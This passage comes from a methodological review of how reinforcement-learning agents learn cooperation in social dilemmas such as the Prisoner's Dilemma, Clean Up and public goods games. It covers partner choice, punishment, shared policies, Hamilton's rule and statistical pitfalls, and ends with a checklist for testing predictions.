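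This advantage depends on mutual cooperation having a positive payoff, which makes no difference in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If the experimenter subtracts 3 from every payoff, the dilemma is the same, but mutual cooperation now earns 0 and being picked is no longer worth anything. The original result therefore supports the theory for games in which an extra meeting with a cooperator is profitable. Son and colleagues' version also meets this condition, since mutual cooperation earns 0.2, and their agents learned to cooperate too.

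In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, agents that explored more went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. Agents that explored too little had trouble reaching the cooperative phase.

### When knowing the opponent reduces cooperation

Son and colleagues tested whether knowing an opponent's identity helps agents cooperate, as one would expect because reciprocity usually requires players to recognise one another. They used a population of 32 agents that could pick any partner, with 20 seeds per condition. When agents saw only the opponent's last move, adding its identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and identities made no significant difference.

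Son and colleagues attribute this to how much defectors and cooperators each have to learn. Others rarely pick a defector, so it only has to learn which victim to exploit. A cooperator gets picked by many agents and has to learn separately how to respond to each of them. Without identities, a cooperator can use one rule for everyone, such as defecting against any agent that has just defected. In most evolutionary models, players are born with their strategies and don't have to learn them.

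Longer records without identities let exploiters tell which agents always cooperate and which retaliate, and pick those that always cooperate. Cooperation still became common, but it took longer.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, kept the payoffs and the choice of partner but used populations of 16 that mixed selfish agents with others that had moral or antisocial rewards. A "utilitarian" agent, for example, receives the sum of both players' payoffs, and a "deontological" one receives a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time. Some types of moral agent made selfish agents more cooperative. This change in the selfish agents is evidence that partner choice can work in mixed populations. Cooperation by utilitarian agents is less informative because their reward already makes it the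 better choice.

### Punishment

Punishment can make cooperation stable if the expected fine is greater than the gain from defecting. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so players who cooperate and leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Evolutionary theorists call this second-order free-riding.

Suppose a player in the running example can give up 0.5 to take 2 from the other. Defecting against a cooperator who always fines defectors then earns 2 instead of 4, while cooperating earns 3, so the threat deters defection. But a learner must also discover that fining is worthwhile. If a fine makes the partner cooperate in the next round, the punisher gives up 0.5 now to gain 3 a round later, which is worthwhile even with a discount factor γ of 0.2. If the partner changes only through training, after 1,000 rounds, the discounted gain is close to zero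 even at γ = 0.99.

Early in training, partners respond to fines in no consistent way, so a selfish agent learns only that fining lowers its own reward. This fits the results in Clean Up, where selfish agents soon stopped fining. The envious agent in Harvest did make others hold back, but the group lost a lot of reward as a result. The agents' behavior thus supports what the theory predicts about the drawbacks of costly punishment more clearly than what it predicts about the benefits.

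The recovery in Perolat and colleagues' commons game isn't good evidence that punishment sustains cooperation either, because agents used their beams to reduce competition, not to punish greed. To show that it does, an experiment would need to record whether agents target defectors and whether the targets then change their behaviour.

An agent gives up much less reward by defecting in retaliation than by imposing a fine. In the running example, an agent whose partner is about to defect loses nothing by defecting too, since it earns 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating. This is probably why selfish agents learn win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat more readily than they learn to impose fines.

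### Contributing to a public good

In evolutionary models on a grid, contributors to a public good can survive even when the multiplier r is less than the number of players n, as long as r/n exceeds a critical value.

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) compares imitators and Q-learners on a grid. The Q-learners see whether most agents around them contribute or defect. Zheng and colleagues report that the critical value of r/n is substantially lower for the Q-learners, and lower still if agents can opt out of the game. Learners therefore contribute in some games where imitators would all defect. They do so only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor, as in the two-player games.

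The increase in contributions can be abrupt. Zheng and colleagues also describe experiments in which Q-learners played in overlapping groups and observed what others did. As r/n rose, contributions jumped first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one. At the moderate level, contributors and defectors formed a chessboard pattern, which helped the first jump and delayed the second.

A higher multiplier isn't the only way to make contributing pay. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses groups of k agents in a world with a good state, where the multiplier is r_A, and a degraded one, where it is r_B. Each contribution costs 1. If one agent in an otherwise cooperative group defects, it saves 1 and loses its own share of the return, r_A/k, for a net gain of 1 − r_A/k. With probability 1/k, the world degrades for a round, which costs the agent r_A − r_B. Contributing is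 therefore the better choice if

$$k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B),$$

as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1, this allows groups of up to four. In a group of four, an agent gains 0.3 by defecting and loses 0.4 on average. In a group of five, the gain is 0.44 and the loss 0.32. Without the degraded state, a multiplier of 2.8 would be enough only for groups of two. In the simulations, too, contributing became less common as groups got larger.

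Reward learning doesn't always produce more cooperation than imitation would. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, studied groups with a mixture of updating rules. Learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak and increased it when the dilemma was strong. Smaller groups cooperated more, in line with the formula above.

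### What kinds of agents and games produced these results?

The table lists the main tests. In the third column, nearly every game is one in which agents choose between two labelled moves.

| Prediction | Learner | Game | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience favours cooperation | Q-learning with a table | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents (Ding and colleagues) | Agrees if the learning rate is low |
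| Patience favours cooperation | Deep Q-network | Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Opposite effect, because attacks pay off later |
| Networks protect cooperators | Q-learning with a table | Prisoner's Dilemma on a partly empty grid (Mangold and colleagues) | More cooperation on emptier grids, partly from isolation |
| Networks protect cooperators | Two deep Q-networks per agent | Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid (Ren and Zeng) | Agrees, but the learning signal favours cooperation |
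| Networks protect cooperators | Deep Q-network | Prisoner's Dilemma on networks (Son and colleagues) | Agrees for sparse networks, cause uncertain |
| Partner choice sustains cooperation | Neural networks trained by Q-learning | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (Anastassacos and colleagues) | Agrees |
| Punishment sustains cooperation | Policy gradients | Clean Up and Harvest (Hughes and colleagues; Wei and colleagues) | Selfish agents stop fining; an envious one continues |
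| Public goods need a sufficient multiplier | Q-learning with a table | Public goods game on a grid (Zheng and colleagues) | Agrees, with a lower threshold than for imitators |

Several of these learners use neural networks, but their task is easy because they receive the partner's last move as a clear signal and respond with one of two moves. In a three-dimensional world, an agent would have to judge from camera images or distance sensors whether its partner is defecting. A single misjudgement has the same effect as an accidental defection, and misjudgements may be far more common than the 1% exploration in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

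The tests also rely on a very large number of rounds. If one round in a Unity game took 50 simulation steps, the 4 million rounds that Ding and colleagues discarded would be 200 million steps. Simulating those steps would take about three weeks per run at the speed that Juliani and colleagues measured for Food Collector. So we can't yet infer much from these results about whether agents in three-dimensional worlds would learn win-stay, lose-shift or anything like it.

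Grid worlds would be a practical intermediate step. For example, researchers could train the same agents in Gathering and Harvest at several discount factors. If the timing of rewards explains the effect of patience, more patient agents should attack more in Gathering and leave more apples to regrow in Harvest.

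## How can the training set-up produce a misleading result?

Whether trained agents behave as a theory predicts can depend on training choices unrelated to the theory. A population may defect because its members never learned to coordinate, or cooperate because no agent explored enough to discover that defecting earns more reward. A few extra training runs usually reveal such errors.

### One network for several agents

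Researchers often train agents with a shared policy to save time. In Unity they can do this by accident, because agents with the same behavior name learn one policy. What the policy learns about cooperation depends on which actions the algorithm credits with each reward.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, let x₁ and x₂ be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 3, so player 1 can expect

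$$V_1 = 1 - x_1 + 3x_2 .$$

If only player 1 becomes more cooperative, V₁ changes at a rate of −1. If both players change together, so that x₁ = x₂ = x, then V₁ = 1 + 2x and the rate is +2, because the partner's change adds 3.

In ordinary policy-gradient training, a policy network shared by both players learns to defect, even though any change to it changes both players and both would be better off if it cooperated. This is because each agent's reward reinforces only that agent's own actions, so each player's experience pushes the network towards defection at a rate of −1.

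A small change to the update reverses this. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) let a policy play against itself and use player 1's reward to reinforce both players' actions. In the running example, the rate becomes −1 + 3 = 2. They prove that in any symmetric game this update points in the same direction as training on the sum of both rewards, and they use it deliberately to encourage cooperation. A researcher who made the same change by mistake would report that selfish agents had learned to cooperate, when in effect the agents had a common reward. A quick check is to run the same code on a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents with individual rewards should learn to defect.

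A group reward also favours cooperation. The pair's total reward is 2 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, so each player who cooperates adds 2 to it, even if the algorithm credits each player only for its own action.

### Clones and Hamilton's rule

Selection among teams of clones has the same effect as changing both players together. If each team consists of two identical agents, and teams that earn more leave more copies, the more cooperative teams spread. Biologists know the general principle as Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Helping at a cost c to give another individual a benefit b spreads if

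$$rb > c,$$

where r is relatedness. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes, and it is 1 for clones and 0 for randomly chosen partners. In the running example, the net effect of helping is −1 + 3r, so cooperation pays when relatedness exceeds one third.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots that pushed food to a wall in groups of eight. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up to benefit the other seven. They varied relatedness by putting different numbers of clones in each group, and bred the robots for 500 generations. They tried 25 combinations of relatedness and c/b (what the giver loses divided by what the others gain), with 20 separate populations for each. Altruism evolved whenever relatedness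 was greater than c/b.

Learning agents follow the rule too if their rewards include relatedness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 independent Q-learners different sets of six genes. Each agent received its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. Agents cooperated with partners whose similarity was above c/b, and without the added term they all defected. The discount factor was 0, so reciprocity can't explain the cooperation. But the designers put relatedness into the reward, so the experiment doesn't explain how agents would come to value their relatives' payoffs.

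A simulation that evaluates each policy by pairing it with a copy of itself sets relatedness to 1, perhaps without the researcher noticing. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, compared this with random pairing. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs and sometimes got stuck, and a partner could give up foraging time to free them. Pairs of clones evolved to help each other, while robots with unrelated partners actively avoided helping, freeing partners they could see less often than they accidentally freed partners they couldn't see.

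### When a shared policy does cooperate

The argument about credit applies to a single round. In repeated play, a shared policy with memory can learn to cooperate, but partly for a reason that would not apply to two separate learners.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two players that share one table of Q values and remember the last round. It proves that they can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. One condition is the threshold for γ from the previous section, which is one half in the running example.

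The same game and learning rule can also support opposite conclusions depending on the starting estimates, which many papers don't report. Suppose γ = 0.6, both players defect at first, and neither explores. Permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the table starts with a value above 2.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, the estimate for defecting eventually falls below it, and both players switch to cooperation. If all values start at 0, a common default, the players defect forever.

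Without exploration, two players that share a table always make the same choice after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They compare only the 3 each earns from joint cooperation with the 1 each earns from joint defection, and never experience the 4 that a player gets for exploiting a cooperator. Separate learners do experience it. Bertrand and colleagues note that such learners still cooperated most of the time in earlier simulations, but their proof doesn't cover separate learners.

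Lerer and Peysakhovich got a different result with policy gradients. They trained policies that saw the last round's moves, and self-play failed to find strategies that sustain cooperation, even when the payoffs strongly favoured it. So we can't assume as a general rule that shared policies will either defect or cooperate.

Large populations that share one network can even cooperate more than those split across several. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) trained 900 agents on a grid with either one deep Q-network or ten, each controlling 90 randomly chosen agents. Weng and Lee conclude that sharing one network makes cooperation fragile, because it declined steadily as exploration increased, while cooperation with ten networks partly recovered at high exploration. But the populations with ten networks cooperated much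 less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define collapse as falling below 55% cooperation for one network and below 15% for ten. Their results support a claim about sensitivity to exploration, not a claim that separate networks produce more cooperation.

### Roles that a shared policy cannot learn

A shared policy gives the same action probabilities to any two agents that observe the same thing, which rules out some divisions of labour. In the version of Chicken from the first section, two separate learners can settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and earns 1 while the other earns 4, an average of 2.5. A shared policy without memory or any sign of which player is which has only one equilibrium, where both players cooperate half the time and earn an average of 2.

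The performance lost by sharing a policy can grow quickly with the number of agents. If five agents must each pick a different one of five jobs and all see the same thing, a shared policy can do no better than choosing at random, which succeeds 3.8% of the time. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the loss can be exponential in a cooperative task with two kinds of agent.

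Agents that share a policy can still act differently, because they usually see different things in the game world. For example, the policy can send the agent nearest the river to clean it. Researchers can also add an identifying number to each agent's observations, which *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls agent indication. One network can then learn a different policy for each number.

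Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with separate networks, but that can change how well agents learn as well as which roles they can take. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares shared and separate networks in StarCraft battles, where teammates have a common goal. With separate networks, the median win rate was almost unchanged on the easiest maps but fell from 91% to 13% on one hard map. If cooperation disappears when a researcher separates the networks, the agents may just need more training. Researchers can also share networks only within groups of agents. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, choose the groups automatically by the agents' abilities and goals.

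Shared networks cause another problem when some agents follow a script. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a five-player public goods game in which the experimenters forced some players to contribute but still trained on their experience. It reports that the other players then contributed more too, even when this lowered their own rewards, and that the effect was stronger with more sharing. The cooperators' training data had changed the others' network, but an observer might think that the cooperators had set an example or rewarded the others for contributing. To rule this out, researchers should keep scripted agents' experience out of the learners' updates.

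### Unwilling or unable to cooperate?

Agents that leave the river dirty may be free-riding, or they may not have learned to coordinate. The standard check is to train the same agents on the common reward, which removes any reason to free-ride. If they still fail, the experiment provides little evidence about selfishness.

The results of Guo, Shi and colleagues for value decomposition networks (VDN) show why the check is necessary. VDN trains agents so that their individual Q values add up to an estimate of the whole team's Q value.

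| Training method | River tiles cleaned in Clean Up | Tokens received as gifts in Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, individual reward | 9 | 0.03 |
| PPO, common reward | 110 | 28 |
| VDN, team value | 14 | 0.01 |

VDN agents behaved much like selfish ones in both worlds, although nothing in their training rewarded selfishness. PPO agents succeeded with the common reward, which shows that the task was learnable, but anyone who had tested only VDN would have to conclude that the agents couldn't learn it.

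Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because a common reward also makes cleaning easier to discover. Selfish agents may therefore need to be trained to clean first, as in Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiments.

Reciprocity needs its own test, because agents with a common reward have no need to reciprocate. André and Nolfi gave their robots an input that showed how often the partner had helped in the past. In ten simulations of 2,000 generations each, unrelated robots never evolved to use it. The researchers then asked whether the robots' networks could produce reciprocal helping at all, and whether it would have paid:

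- They rewarded robots directly for helping only helpful partners, and the robots evolved to do so. The network was therefore capable of reciprocity.
- They measured the payoffs of these reciprocators against selfish robots and against robots that always helped. Reciprocators did badly when they were very rare, but could spread once they were common enough.
- They added about one reciprocator per generation to evolving populations. Reciprocity lasted in all 15 simulations.

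So reciprocity was possible and could be beneficial, but it didn't evolve. Of the reciprocators the researchers bred, the one most similar to a selfish robot differed from it in 15 connection weights, and robots with only some of those changes did poorly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to forage. In a standard evolutionary model, by contrast, a single mutation can turn a defector into a tit-for-tat player. A negative result from trained agents may likewise mean that the steps towards a strategy bring no benefit, even if the finished strategy does.

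### Have the agents missed a way to defect?

Agents may appear to cooperate only because they have not learned to defect effectively. Researchers can check for this by freezing the cooperative agents, replacing one of them with a new selfish agent, and training the new agent until it stops improving. Its policy then approximates a best response, which is the policy that earns the most against those particular partners. If the new agent earns more than the one it replaced, the cooperation was not an equilibrium.

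Lanctot and colleagues measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best response while the others keep their policies. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, two players that always cooperate could each gain 1 a round by defecting, so the sum is 2. Two players that use win-stay, lose-shift with γ above one half have nothing to gain by switching, so the sum is 0. Both pairs cooperate in every round, so cooperation rates alone wouldn't distinguish them.

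Aghajohari and colleagues used this check on agents trained with POLA, an improved version of LOLA, in a small version of Coins. Two POLA agents earned 0.23 each per step, while two agents that always cooperated earned 0.34. The best response was a search program that simulates possible continuations of the game before each move. It earned more against POLA agents by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. The program cooperated fully against agents trained with the researchers' own method. That comparison used only three training runs for the researchers' method and six for POLA.

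A profitable deviation proves that the original agents missed something, but a new agent that finds none may have missed the same thing. Researchers should therefore train several new agents and start at least one from a policy that can already attack or free-ride. A search program is a stronger test where it is practical, but it needs a simulator it can run forward from any point and takes a lot of computation in large worlds.

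### Settings that decide the outcome

Exploration, the discount factor and the size of the network can each change whether agents cooperate. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, none of the runs led to cooperation when agents took a random action 20% of the time. With less exploration and a low learning rate, cooperation was very likely.

Weng and Lee also found less cooperation when agents explored more during training, even though every final test used the same low level of exploration and no learning. The agents had therefore learned something different and were not just making more random moves. Their estimated values for cooperating and defecting became almost equal. Agents that rate both actions equally cooperate half the time under softmax exploration, whatever the temperature, so a cooperation rate near 50% may come from agents that have learned no preference. Researchers can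 detect this by also reporting how often agents cooperate when they always take the action with the higher estimate.

When Weng and Lee told the agents both the current exploration temperature and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer declined with exploration. Either one alone helped only in some conditions. Part of the decline therefore came from the agents lacking this information, not from the payoffs.

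Theory often gives a threshold for the discount factor, and a good experiment tests values on both sides of it. The theory rarely includes network size, but larger networks had opposite effects on cooperation in Gathering and Wolfpack, so researchers should try at least two sizes.

Tuning can also introduce bias. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the one with the most cooperation will tend to overstate how much the agents cooperate. It is safer to choose settings by a criterion unrelated to the hypothesis, such as how well a lone agent harvests, and then to run the experiment with new seeds.

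### Games with a known last round

Most simulations stop after a fixed number of steps, but theories of repeated play usually assume that another round is always possible. Bertrand and colleagues stress that cooperative equilibria in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depend on this assumption. It is equivalent to assuming that the game ends at random, with probability γ of another round after each one.

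In six rounds of the running example against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 18. It can earn 19 by defecting only in the last round, because the partner has no chance to respond. If both players reason this way, they will both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If the game instead continues with probability 5/6 after each round, it still lasts six rounds on average, but defecting once gains 1 and then loses an expected 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 in the next round.

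An agent can exploit a fixed end only if it can tell that the end is near. Aghajohari and colleagues' agents played exactly six rounds but saw only the previous moves, so they couldn't tell which round was last, and they learned tit-for-tat. An agent with a recurrent network could count rounds, and an agent in Harvest might judge the time from how many apples are left. To check whether a fixed end affects the results, researchers can plot cooperation against time within the episode and repeat the experiment with random endings. A sharp drop in cooperation just before a fixed end would suggest the agents have learned when the game stops.

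### Policies that fit only their training partners

Agents that learn together can develop habits that work only with each other, as Lanctot and colleagues found when they swapped partners between training runs. If D is the average reward of partners that trained together and O the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

$$\frac{D - O}{D}.$$

On the smallest laser-tag map, agents earned an average reward of 30.44 when playing with the agents they had trained with, but 20.03 with agents from separate training runs, a loss of 34%. The percentage loss was about twice as large on two larger maps, where agents saw less of what was going on. When agents instead trained against a mixture of earlier policies, the losses on the three maps fell to 6%, 8% and 15%.

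These figures come from 2017 experiments on small grid maps, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is for current agents. Agents in more recent work still have trouble with unfamiliar partners. The POLA agents in Aghajohari and colleagues' experiments lost out to a kind of opponent they had never trained with, and Melting Pot exists because results obtained with training partners can mislead.

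When agents in a social dilemma earn less reward with new partners, it is easy to mistake the cause. Two cooperative agents from different runs may have learned different signs of good intentions, so each treats the other as a defector, or they may collide in doorways without any hostility. Swapping partners among agents that trained on the common reward helps to separate these cases. If those agents lose about as much reward as selfish agents do, the problem is probably coordination. If only the selfish agents lose reward, the cause is more likely to be how they respond to suspected defection.

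### How many runs are enough?

Suppose 6 of 10 training runs end in cooperation and the other 4 in defection. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of cooperative runs is then 31% to 83% (Wilson method). If another condition gives 9 cooperative runs out of 10, a difference at least this large would arise about 30% of the time if the conditions were equivalent. With 60 cooperative runs out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. If none of 10 runs end in cooperation, the interval still extends up to 28%, so ten runs are too few to show that the agents never cooperate.

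The choice of summary statistic can also mislead. If agents in the 6 cooperative runs always cooperate and those in the other 4 never do, the mean cooperation rate is 60%, although no run had a rate near that. The median is 100%, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results, is 70%. Only a plot of the individual runs shows that there were two distinct outcomes.

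Similarly, in Waibel and colleagues' robots, average altruism stayed close to its starting value of one half when relatedness equalled c/b. But the variance between populations, on a standardised measure, was more than ten times as high as when Hamilton's rule favoured one behaviour. The average alone would have hidden this variation, which the rule predicts because selection is then neutral and each population drifts.

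The sample size is the number of independent training runs, not the number of agents or test episodes. Weng and Lee's 900 agents all learned in one population, so their sample size is 30, the number of seeds. The number of seeds varies widely between studies. The StarCraft comparison used 6, and Bertrand and colleagues used 100 for each setting. The configuration that Guo, Shi and colleagues list for PPO in Clean Up starts a single seed, so anyone who reuses it has to add more.

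Current advice in reinforcement learning is to use around ten runs or more per condition, give a confidence interval with every average, and publish the settings and the results of each run. Many guides recommend the interquartile mean because one unusual run has little effect on it. That is sensible for comparing benchmark scores, but in a social dilemma the rare run in which agents cooperate may be the most interesting result, so researchers should also report the share of runs that reach each outcome.

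### A checklist for testing a prediction

1. Before training, write down the prediction, the payoffs, matching and patience that it assumes, and the result that would count against it.
2. Measure the payoffs of cooperating and defecting in the exact version of the world that the agents will play.
3. Give each agent its own network and its own reward, unless sharing is part of the hypothesis. Confirm that the same code produces defection in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.
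4. Train the agents on the common reward. If they can't cooperate even then, change the world or the algorithm before going on.
5. Train new selfish agents against frozen copies of any agents that cooperate.
6. Vary exploration, the discount factor, network size and the way episodes end, and report where the result changes.
7. Test agents with partners from other training runs.
8. Fix the number of seeds in advance and show every run.
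9. Remove the mechanism that the theory relies on and leave everything else the same. If the theory credits reciprocity, for example, hide the partner's past moves. If the agents still learn to cooperate, something else is producing the cooperation.
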